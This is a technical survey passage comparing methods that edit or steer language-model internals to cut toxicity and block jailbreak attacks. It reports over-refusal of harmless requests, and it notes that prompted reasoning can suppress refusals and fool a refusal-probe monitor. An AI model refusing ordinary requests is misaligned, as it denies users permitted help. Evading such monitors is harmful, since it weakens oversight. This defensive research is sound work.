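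Whether editing reduces toxicity depends on which layers are edited. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, editing layers 15 to 24 reduced toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, but editing only the first ten layers raised it to 74.6%.

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS, using 500 pairs, with DPO training, using 2,000 pairs. They measured toxicity as the average Detoxify score on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts in RealToxicityPrompts.

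| Model | Toxicity (%): unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS gave lower toxicity than DPO in four of the five models, although neither reduced toxicity much in OPT. The edited models' perplexities are not comparable with those reported for SASA because they measure how well each model predicts Wikipedia text. They can show whether editing damaged the model, but not whether the text it generates is fluent.

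In a separate test on GPT-2, ProFS raised the perplexity of the generated text only slightly, from 18.5 to 19.0. DExperts, which uses two extra models to adjust the next-token probabilities, reduced toxicity much further, to 13.9%, but raised perplexity to 26.4.

### Swapped labels

ProFS hardly depends on which text in a pair has the toxic label. Swapping the labels of the second pair in the example changes its difference to (−8, −6). Its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) changes from 10 to −10, but the square is still 100, so SVD finds the same direction. But the average difference changes from about (3.8, 3.3) to (−1.5, −0.7), which is nearly the opposite direction.

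DPO is closer to averaging. Uppaal and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, its first training step adds up contributions from the toxic and non-toxic embeddings of all the pairs, so labelling errors can cancel the signal. In their test on GPT-2 Medium with half the labels swapped, toxicity was 51.4% after DPO, higher than in the unedited model, and 28.2% after ProFS.

This robustness covers only one kind of error. Disagreements about toxicity are often about whether a text is toxic at all. If neither text in a pair is toxic, SVD may pick up some other difference between them.

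### Two objections and a single subspace

*Projecting Out the Malice* raises two objections to earlier methods. The first is that when a method finds individual toxic vectors in the feed-forward networks and switches them off, the model can rebuild their contribution from the remaining vectors. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0). Neither (0.1, 1) nor (0, −1) looks toxic, but ten times their sum is (1, 0). Projecting out the toxic direction prevents this, because it changes the two vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of those has a toxic component.

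Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. This result fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 stored vectors and many of the others may have been slightly toxic from the start.

The second objection is that ProFS estimates a separate subspace for each layer, even though some layers carry little information about toxicity. In those layers, the differences between paired texts are mostly noise. The researchers used 500 pairs to extract the strongest direction at every layer. In the middle layers, this direction was often close to swearwords, but in the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium it was close to single letters and words such as "and" and "the". The objection has some merit because ProFS edits those last layers.

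Their own method, GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression), builds one subspace for the whole network:

1. At each layer, it uses SVD to extract several candidate directions, much as ProFS does.
2. It lists the tokens closest to each candidate and calculates the share that appear on a list of bad words.
3. It keeps candidates whose share is well above average. If the average is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average, a candidate needs a share above 0.25.
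4. It applies principal component analysis to the remaining candidates and projects the resulting directions out of the feed-forward networks in a chosen range of layers.

The final subspace had 5 to 14 dimensions, out of 2,560 to 5,120 in the models tested. The table gives the average Detoxify score, from 0 to 1, for ten-token continuations of the challenging prompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

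| Model | Toxicity: unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity: unedited | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
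| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 17.4 |

GLOSS had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than ProFS in all six models, though the difference in toxicity was tiny for Gemma. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not reduce toxicity in Qwen3-8B (0.462) and raised perplexity to 13.8, so the benefit depends on choosing the right directions. A much simpler method, in which the model checks its own answers and rewrites or withholds the harmful ones, did about as well in some models. It lowered toxicity in Qwen3-8B to 0.243 without changing the weights, but needed extra computation for each answer.

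The list of bad words also reintroduces some faults of word filters. One of the directions that GLOSS removed from GPT-J was close to "males", "Females" and "Sex", and one in Llama was close to "male" and "female". The researchers say that another measure of toxicity could replace the list, and may be needed for culturally specific or implicit harm.

### Editing only the output layer

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue in *Redefining Experts* that earlier methods fail to distinguish the parts of a network that help it recognise toxic text from those that help it produce such text, and that suppressing both damages the model. Their method, EigenShift, therefore edits only the output matrix, which turns the context embedding h into logits.

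EigenShift applies SVD to this matrix itself, not to differences between texts. The logits are then a sum over directions:

logits = σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · h)u₂ + …

Here vᵢ is a direction in the embedding space, uᵢ lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the singular value σᵢ sets its strength. For each direction, Shaik and colleagues compared the average of vᵢ · h just before toxic tokens with its average just before non-toxic ones. They selected the directions with the largest increase before toxic tokens and multiplied their singular values by a number α below 1. Setting α = 0 removes the directions completely.

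On RealToxicityPrompts, EigenShift lowered the toxicity rate of LLaMA-2 from 11.1% to 4.7%, while perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8. It worked better on MPT-7B, where toxicity fell from 11.1% to 2.3% and perplexity hardly changed. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity fell only from 8.8% to 8.0%. The older approach of setting individual "toxicity neurons" to zero eliminated toxicity in LLaMA-2 but raised perplexity above 43,000.

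The LLaMA-2 result required removing 1,024 of the 4,096 directions, which is hard to call a small toxic subspace. Small differences between settings are also unreliable. Removing five directions gave a toxicity rate of 9.4%, while weakening five directions by only a tenth gave 9.3%.

As evidence for separate roles, Shaik and colleagues report that toxic and non-toxic text are easier to tell apart using vectors from the middle and later-middle layers than using those from the last layers. This shows where toxicity is easiest to recognise, but not that the model uses different directions to produce it.

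### Projecting while the model runs

Singh and colleagues leave all the weights unchanged and project the last layer's vector as the model writes. For each token that they have labelled toxic, they calculate the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to h, which is the direction in which a small change to h would make the token likelier fastest. They apply SVD to the gradients, keep the top directions as V, and replace h with

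h − βVVᵀh

For Mistral-7B they chose β = 0.5, which removes half of the toxic component. Perplexity rose sharply from about β = 0.7.

If the logits are dot products with h, the gradient for a token is its output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output vectors. The directions therefore depend heavily on which words are labelled toxic. Context helps determine the labels, but the projection then suppresses similar words in every context.

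Singh and colleagues also tested ProFS and EigenShift under the same conditions. The table gives toxicity in per cent, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | ProFS | EigenShift | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 (7.7) | 34.8 (8.9) | 34.6 (11.6) | 31.4 (9.2) |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3 (9.0) | 28.7 (10.5) | 24.6 (13.2) | 25.9 (12.2) |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 (13.4) | 42.3 (16.0) | 44.8 (25.5) | 36.2 (15.3) |
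| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 (30.0) | 24.5 (33.5) | 54.9 (30.0) | 53.9 (30.2) |

No method is best for every model. Singh and colleagues attribute their method's failure on GPT-2 Medium to the model's small size, but ProFS more than halved toxicity in the same model. A more likely reason is that their method and EigenShift act only at the end of the network, while ProFS edits many layers.

Singh and colleagues combined projection with a classifier, intervening more strongly only where the classifier predicted toxicity. Mistral-7B's toxicity fell to 28.6% at a perplexity of 8.6, and both results were better than those from projecting at every step.

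Belo and colleagues extended the approach from toxic wording to harmful answers. Their method rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, then projects out directions found in answers that comply with harmful requests. A larger Llama model judged eight models' answers to four sets of prompts. The method produced more harmless answers than the unmodified model in 23 of the 32 comparisons, but it beat ProFS in only 17.

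### Whether the edited model still recognises toxicity

Removing toxic directions from a model might also make it worse at recognising or discussing toxicity. Moderating comments, supporting victims of abuse and summarising a court case all require some understanding of offensive or violent language.

The risk depends on the type of edit. EigenShift does not change the vectors inside the network, so a probe on those vectors classifies a given text as before. Halving a component, as Singh and colleagues do, brings toxic and non-toxic texts closer together, but a newly fitted boundary could still separate them. Removing the component completely destroys information at that point in the network. ProFS and GLOSS also change the vectors in many layers, although a probe might still detect toxicity in other directions. Even if a probe can detect toxicity, the model may not answer correctly when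 a user asks whether a comment is abusive, because its answer is computed through the edited parts.

The general tests in these papers hardly measure whether an edited model still understands toxic text. ProFS lowered Mistral 7B's average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tasks from 64.2% to 63.6%, and EigenShift changed scores on algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy by at most three points, but neither set of tasks involves judging toxic text. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also weak evidence of how well a model understands insults.

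When Uppaal and colleagues tried some prompts on an edited Mistral 7B, it refused requests that had harmful intentions but no toxic words, and it could still follow harmless instructions that contained toxic words. This is encouraging, but they give examples instead of an accuracy score. They had also edited this model with general preference data, not the toxic and non-toxic pairs from their main experiment.

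Belo and colleagues measured how well models predict harmful answers. After their method removed 20 directions from Phi-3 Instruct, the model's perplexity rose from 5.2 to 18.8 on harmful answers and from 2.3 to 3.8 on safe ones. They wanted the rise on harmful answers, since it makes those answers less likely. It also means the model has become worse at modelling harmful text, though not necessarily at recognising it.

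The examples in *Projecting Out the Malice* are more worrying. One prompt begins a woman's account of a man shoving his hand somewhere, and most of the unedited models continued it as a sexual assault. In five of the six models edited with GLOSS, the man reached for her phone, wallet or purse instead. The paper presents these continuations as successes, and Detoxify gave them low scores. A model that avoids the subject so consistently may be unreliable for writing about real assaults, although these continuations are not factual errors, since the prompt does not specify what happened. In one example, EigenShift made a milder change of the same kind, turning a report of rape into a report of assault.

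A direct test would have each model label the statements in ToxiGen before and after the edit, and then summarise factual reports of abuse. None of these papers reports such a test. Until someone runs one, an operator who needs a model for both writing and moderation would do better to keep an unedited copy for moderation.

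## Several boundaries at once

A single boundary works best when unacceptable text is all of one kind. Toxic comments come close to this, because many rely on insults and swearing. Harmful text is more varied. A fraudulent job advert, a bomb recipe and somebody's leaked address have little in common except that a model should not write them. They may therefore be in different parts of the embedding space, with harmless text between them.

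### Half-spaces and polytopes

Suppose that a bomb recipe is at (4, 0) in two dimensions, a leaked address at (0, 3) and a harmless text halfway between them at (2, 1.5). No straight line can separate the harmless text from the other two, because a half-plane that contains two points also contains every point between them. Three lines can do it, if a text counts as safe only when it satisfies all three of these constraints:

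- x₁ ≤ 3
- x₂ ≤ 2
- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4

The recipe breaks the limit on x₁, the address breaks the limit on x₂, and the harmless text satisfies every limit. A text at (2.5, 1.8) is within the limits on x₁ and x₂, but its coordinates add up to 4.3, which breaks the limit on their sum, so it is also unsafe.

Each constraint defines a half-space, and the safe region is their intersection. Such a region is called a polytope, and its flat sides are facets. (Strictly, many mathematicians use the word only for regions that are closed on all sides.) With K facets, a text at x is safe if

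φₖ · x ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

where φₖ is the direction of a facet and ξₖ is its threshold. The difference φₖ · x − ξₖ is the violation. It is positive on the unsafe side, whereas the margin in SASA is positive on the safe side.

### The Safety Polytope

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learned a region of this kind from examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. Their method, the Safety Polytope, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. They recorded the model's vector at layer 20 for every token of each answer in the training data. If an answer was unsafe, they labelled all its vectors unsafe, including those for harmless words.

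A concept encoder then turns each vector h into a longer list of features:

f = max(0, Ah + c)

Training determines A and c, and the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero. For Llama2-7B, the encoder turns 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features, and a penalty keeps most of the features at or near zero. A direction in the original space often responds to several unrelated concepts, which the encoder is meant to separate.

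The facets come from a hinge loss similar to that of a support vector machine. The penalties are

- for a safe text: Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)
- for an unsafe text: max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z)

Here κ is the required safety distance and z is the one facet that training assigns to the unsafe text. A safe text must satisfy every constraint by at least κ, but an unsafe text only has to break one of them by κ. In the two-dimensional example with κ = 0.5, a safe text at (2.7, 0) is 0.3 inside the limit on x₁, so its penalty is 0.2. Training adjusts the directions, the thresholds and the encoder together to lower the total penalty.

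Each unsafe text is first assigned to the facet that it violates most. To keep a few facets from receiving all the unsafe texts, the procedure randomly moves some texts to other facets that they also violate. Chen and colleagues still found that many facets were inactive, meaning that texts in the training data rarely violated them. They suspect a flaw in the loss. Once no unsafe text violates a facet, the procedure is unlikely to assign one to it, and safe texts can only push the facet further away.

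### Moving a vector back inside

If a vector is outside the polytope while the model is writing, the method looks for the closest vector inside:

minimise ‖h₀ − h‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k

where h₀ is the original vector and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in its coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, a text at (4, 1) breaks the limits on x₁ and on the sum. The nearest safe point is (3, 1), which satisfies both. The model computes its remaining layers from the new vector and picks the next token. Vectors already inside the polytope stay where they are.

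In practice, Chen and colleagues take 100 small steps to reduce a weighted sum of the distance and the violations, so the vector may not end up inside the safe region. The sum can include another term that rewards moving deeper into the region. For Qwen2-1.5B, they gave this term a weight of 5,000 and the violations a weight of 10, so the vector may move much farther than necessary for that model.

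They tested the method on nine kinds of attack, meaning prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model that would normally refuse. They took the training data from the three most successful kinds. For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network of similar size as a safety classifier and steered with it in the same way. All figures in the table are percentages, and attack success is the average over the nine kinds.

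| Model | Classification accuracy: polytope | Neural network | Attack success: no defence | Steering with polytope | Steering with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.24 | 97.28 | 12.92 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 90.82 | 92.90 | 55.77 | 3.25 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 83.96 | 87.56 | 27.57 | 11.81 | 16.4 |

Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Qwen2 were of one kind, which succeeded every time with or without steering. Steering hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. They fell from 45.8% to 45.7% for Llama2 and from 63.4% to 63.3% for Ministral, and stayed at 52.7% for Qwen2.

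Part of the improvement in Ministral may come from incoherent answers, which are unlikely to count as successful attacks. Chen and colleagues report that steering often made this model incoherent under attack. Its answers to ordinary questions remained coherent.

The polytope also wrongly flags many harmless tokens in Ministral. When Chen and colleagues replaced flagged tokens with "Sorry" instead of steering, the MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. Steering seems to hide these mistakes because a small change to the vector usually leaves a harmless answer intact.

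### A good classifier can be a poor guide

The neural network was the more accurate classifier for all three models, but steering with it worked less well. In Ministral, steering with it made three of the nine kinds of attack more successful than with no defence.

An accurate classifier may still steer badly. Its accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary a text is on, but steering also depends on where the model ends up when it follows the classifier's score, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, if harmful answers usually begin with "Sure, here is", a classifier can be very accurate by detecting that opening, but removing it does not make the rest of the answer safe. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests of single directions, the best directions for sorting were likewise not the best for steering.

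Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an explicit geometric model only partly explains their defence's success, although they conclude that it is the deciding factor. Without the concept encoder, an average of 51.5% of attacks on Ministral succeeded against the polytope across seven kinds of attack, compared with about 48% with no defence. Adding the encoder reduced this to 1.7%, so flat facets alone were not enough in this model. In Qwen2, however, the polytope worked slightly better without the encoder.

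Nor are neural networks always poor guides. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, trained small networks whose boundaries can curve, using a loss much like the polytope's: safe vectors must satisfy every constraint and unsafe ones must break at least one. Each network gives a score b(h) that is positive in the safe region. When a vector is outside, the method takes the change since the previous token, v, and replaces it with the closest change u that satisfies

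g · u + αb(h) ≥ 0

where g is the direction in which b rises fastest and α sets the strength. With a single constraint, the solution is a formula:

u = v + g · max(0, −g · v − αb(h)) / ‖g‖²

If g = (1, 0), b(h) = −2, α = 0.01 and v = (−1, 3), then u = (0.02, 3). The method cancels the movement away from safety, adds a slight movement towards it and leaves the other coordinate unchanged. It takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for the Safety Polytope's 100 steps.

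Tran and colleagues also retested the Safety Polytope with a stricter split between training and test data. Chen and colleagues had held back some of the attack prompts for testing, so requests for the same harmful thing could appear in both sets. Tran and colleagues kept 80 of the 400 harmful behaviours out of training entirely. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, over nine kinds of attack.

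| Model | No defence | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 |

The polytope did much worse on Ministral than in the original paper, and it did not help Llama2 at all. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, although Tran and colleagues say that changing the polytope's steering strength did not close the gap. The results still make the original figures seem optimistic for harmful requests outside the polytope's training data.

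They also show that MMLU, a general-knowledge test, can miss damage to other abilities. Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 12.6% with the polytope and to 13.0% with BarrierSteer, while its MMLU score stayed the same. Stronger steering harms general knowledge too. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 in Qwen2 lowered its MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8% and raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 29% to 77%.

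### Many facets or one direction

Chen and colleagues needed about 20 facets for the best protection in Llama2 and about 30 in the other two models. Shah and colleagues seem to have found a much simpler structure. They stacked the directions of their 55 harm probes into a matrix and applied SVD. In every layer but one of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length.

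A convex region can have more facets than dimensions. For example, an octagon has eight sides in two dimensions. But a convex region on a line is an interval with at most two ends, so dozens of facets would add nothing if only one direction mattered.

Other directions can still matter even when the first accounts for 95%. Take two probes with directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first direction found by SVD is (1, 0), and it accounts for 200 of the total squared length of 202, or 99%. If both thresholds are zero, a text at (0, 5) scores 5 on the first probe and −5 on the second, so only the first probe flags it. The smaller components determine the result wherever the large one is close to the threshold.

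The data Shah and colleagues used to train their probes may also have exaggerated the shared direction. The ten harmful prompts for each probe came from one dataset and the ten safe ones from another. Any difference between the two datasets, such as the style of the questions, would affect all 55 probes. The probes' average accuracy was 90% on held-out data but only 65% on prompts from other sources. When the researchers grouped the probes by direction, the groups did not match the dataset's categories of harm.

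They also removed each probe's direction from the model's vectors and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so the vectors also held information about harm outside the original direction. Steering with the dominant direction still raised Llama's share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 100%. Against a stronger attack, it reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama but left it at 100% in Qwen2-7B.

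Other experiments fit a combination of one large shared component and several smaller ones:

- In Chen and colleagues' tests on BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, one facet classified the mixed data almost as well as many did (81.2% against 82.2% for Llama2).
- Tran and colleagues trained a separate constraint for each of 14 categories and steered Qwen2-1.5B with one at a time. On average, this cut harmful answers across all the categories from 22.77% to 4.74%. Using all 14 together cut them to 0.86%.
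- Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a Llama model's vectors before and after safety training. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse a request, and smaller directions responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

The evidence from Pan and colleagues is indirect, because it concerns refusal and not harmfulness itself. A constraint trained on one kind of harm removed about four fifths of the harmful answers overall, so the kinds must share a good deal. But they also differ, because most of the remaining harmful answers disappeared only when the 14 separate constraints were combined. The two findings therefore do not conflict. A single direction can be nearly enough to sort a mixed collection of texts, while steering benefits from the smaller differences between kinds of harm.

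To combine its constraints, BarrierSteer uses a smooth version of the minimum:

B(h) = −(1/κ) log Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

Here κ controls the smoothing and is unrelated to the polytope's safety distance. B is always below the lowest individual score, so a positive B guarantees that every constraint is satisfied. But B is slightly too strict near the corners. With κ = 10 and two scores of 0.05, B is about −0.02, even though the vector satisfies both constraints. BarrierSteer does not steer such a vector, because it acts only when at least one individual score is negative.

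### Choosing constraints by geometry

An operator must still choose how many facets to use. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) first tried different numbers for each BeaverTails category, starting from random directions. The best number for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25. For categories such as discrimination and violence, extra facets mostly duplicated existing ones without improving accuracy.

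They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder. This also produces a long list of features that are mostly zero, but it must reconstruct the original vector from them, so it cannot discard much information. They clustered the unsafe texts in the new space and gave each cluster one plane, with the cluster's centre as its starting direction. This gave two planes for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of roughly 95% to 99%.

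The experiment shows that two planes are often enough, but not that one would be too few. Uehara and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them. The score is not defined for a single cluster, so two was the lowest number they could choose. In the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, using two planes could reduce accuracy. For child abuse, accuracy was 93.1% with five randomly initialised planes and 83.3% with two.

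Covering all harmful text may take more planes than the two used for one category. When Uehara and colleagues trained one model on every category, they used 36 constraints, the total of those used for each category separately. This is close to the 20 to 30 facets that worked best for Chen and colleagues.

Uehara and colleagues also tried cones. Each cone has a tip a, an axis φ of length 1 and an opening angle α, and it encloses unsafe text. A text at z is inside if

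(z − a) · φ > ‖z − a‖ cos α

which means that the line from the tip to z makes an angle of less than α with the axis. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero, and the cone becomes an ordinary half-space. On the mixed data, cones reached an accuracy of 95.6% and the polytope 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to differences in the lengths of its direction vectors, which the cone model removes, so the gap may have little to do with shape. A quarter of the cones opened to the full 90 degrees and became flat.

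All of these accuracies are for text from the same dataset as the training examples, and the paper does not test steering. A small moderation test showed a trade-off that is poor unless harmful prompts are common. Adding the polytope to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Whether the safe region is convex

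A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Half-spaces are convex, and so are their intersections, which include polytopes. If a polytope is used as the safe region, any point between two points inside it is therefore also classed as safe. For example, if two safe texts are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a harmful one is at (2, 0), any polytope that contains both safe texts also contains the harmful one, however many facets it has.

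The assumption has some support from psychology. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions in the space people use to judge similarity. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) looked for the same property in neural networks in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, picked ten equally spaced points between their internal vectors, and counted how many the rest of the network also assigned to that class. Regions were approximately convex in networks for images, sound and text, and usually more convex after the networks were trained further on the classes.

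But the text classes in that study were 20 discussion topics, not safe and unsafe text. Safe text is a broader category than a topic, covering everything from recipes to tax advice. If each kind of harm is a natural concept with its own convex region, safe text occupies the rest of the space, which need not be convex. Uehara and colleagues' cones are an example. With the tip at (0, 0), the axis along (1, 0) and an angle of 45 degrees, the points (3, 4) and (3, −4) are outside the cone and therefore safe, but the point halfway between them, (3, 0), is inside it.

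Chen and colleagues justify the polytope with a result about policies, which are rules for choosing what to write. If one policy produces harmful answers 1% of the time and another 3%, choosing between them with equal probability produces harmful answers 2% of the time. So if two policies are each within a limit on harmful answers, any random mixture of them is too. This reasoning holds for averages over many texts, but the Safety Polytope classifies individual texts by their vectors. The midpoint between the vectors of two safe answers does not represent a random choice between them, and there may be no text with that vector.

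The concept encoder makes the assumption less restrictive. Suppose that h is a single number and the encoder produces two features, max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Requiring their sum to be at least 1 sets a flat boundary in the feature space. The values h = −2 and h = 2 meet this requirement but h = 0 does not, so the safe region in the model's space is not convex. The Safety Polytope can therefore represent harmful text with safe text on both sides, if training finds suitable features.

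Curved boundaries also avoid the assumption, and they seem to help. When Tran and colleagues replaced the 14 neural constraints in BarrierSteer with flat ones fitted directly to the model's vectors, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.86% to 2.89%. The unsteered model's rate was 22.77%, so most of the benefit in this test did not depend on curved boundaries.

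## What the boundary measures, and whether it holds on new text

Even when a boundary separates two groups of labelled texts, we may not know which difference between them it depends on. Toxic comments usually contain offensive words, many such comments cause harm, and a model with safety training will often refuse to write them. A boundary fitted to these comments could track toxic wording, harmful content or the model's tendency to refuse. These properties often occur together in training data, but in ordinary use they also occur separately.

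| Text | Toxic wording | Harmful | Refusal by a safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat full of insults | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| A polite request for help with defrauding pensioners | No | Yes | Likely |
| A history lesson that quotes a slur | Yes | No | Possible |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | No | No | Possible, because of "kill" |

The last question is about stopping a computer program. Toxicity and harmfulness are properties of the text, but refusal also depends on which model is given the text.

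Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional space measures offensive wording and the second measures harm. If the unfavourable training texts average (4, 4) and the favourable ones average (0, 0), the difference of means points along (1, 1), and the boundary midway between the means is where the dot product with (1, 1) equals 4. A politely worded fraud request at (0, 4) and a harmless quotation of a slur at (4, 0) both score 4, so both fall on the boundary. There is no basis for classifying either one, because offensive wording and harm always rose together in the training data.

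### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared a harm direction with a refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harm direction was the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, and the refusal direction was the difference of means between requests the model refused and requests it answered.

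The harm direction separated the two kinds of request very well, with average scores 5.01 standard deviations apart. If the scores were bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify only about 0.6% of requests. The cosine between this direction and a refusal direction from later in the model's processing was 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees, so the model seems to represent harmfulness and refusal largely separately.

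However, the cosine depends on where and how the directions are measured. When both were measured at the end of the user's request, it was 0.977, an angle of 12 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to overlapping examples. If a model refuses most harmful requests, the two contrasts compare nearly the same texts. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. A better test would include many harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because only with these can we tell whether a direction tracks harmfulness or refusal.

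Another experiment changed the model's refusals without changing the requests. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. When the reasoning started with an argument excusing a harmful request, the model complied with six out of ten, and with five when the test was repeated. The samples are small, but they show why a refusal probe could be a poor monitor. An attack that persuades a model not to refuse might also lower the refusal probe's score, while a harm probe's score could stay high.

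Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, another open model, by copying parts of the internal vectors from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. The copied parts lay along 1 to 16 directions associated with moral content. The table gives the share of the full effect that each partial copy reproduced, first on the model's moral judgement and then on its refusal.

| Directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
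|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, so the wider range of moral content added nothing. But with only 42 pairs, the uncertainty range for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the figures were 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on broad moral content. Removing the refusal direction hardly affected OLMo's moral judgements but lowered Llama's accuracy on them from 75% to 60%.

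Safety training also changes the refusal direction much more than the moral ones. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the refusal directions before and after this training was 0.155, compared with 0.757 for the moral directions. A boundary based on refusals is therefore specific to one version of a model, and an operator should refit it after further training.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

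Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asked Llama-2-7B-Chat whether a company had really decided to "shitcan" a project. The model said it could not confirm the cancellation and criticised the user's language.

They tested how well a linear probe could tell 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless prompts of the kind that models tend to refuse. They measured this by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

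| Layer | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.612 | 0.684 | 0.761 | 0.858 | 0.737 | 0.716 | 0.686 | 0.678 |

The probe ranks about 14% of such pairs wrongly at layer 13 and about 32% at layer 29. The choice of layer clearly matters for this distinction, and a boundary near the end of the network would be a poor choice. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the choice hardly mattered after the early layers.

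One likely reason is that texts with the same next word need similar final vectors. If the model begins its response to both kinds of prompt with an apology, the distinction at layer 13 may fade because the model doesn't use it.

The lower scores from Chen, Hao and colleagues are probably a better guide to difficult cases than the seemingly contradictory result in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026). In that study, a probe distinguished proper refusals from over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly from the first layer. But the harmless prompts were tasks such as "Analyse the sentiment of: 'How to kill a person?'", whereas the harmful ones were mostly direct requests from other datasets. Maskey and colleagues warn that the probe may have detected these differences in wording.

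Over-refusal also varies with the task. Maskey and colleagues found that the over-refusal directions for translation, sentiment analysis and other tasks differed, and that their average had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.41 with the direction for proper refusals. Removing the proper-refusal direction from the model reduced proper refusals from 68% to 20% and reduced over-refusals by less. Steering each task separately eliminated over-refusal in their test and preserved more of the proper refusals.

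Training can also reduce over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues start by observing that refusals are repetitive, so training examples that contain them tend to change a model's weights in similar ways. Ten directions accounted for 78% of the total squared length of the weight changes for harmful prompts paired with refusals, 57% for harmless prompts paired with the same refusals, and 29% for harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. Learning to refuse harmful prompts can therefore push the model towards refusing harmless ones that look similar.

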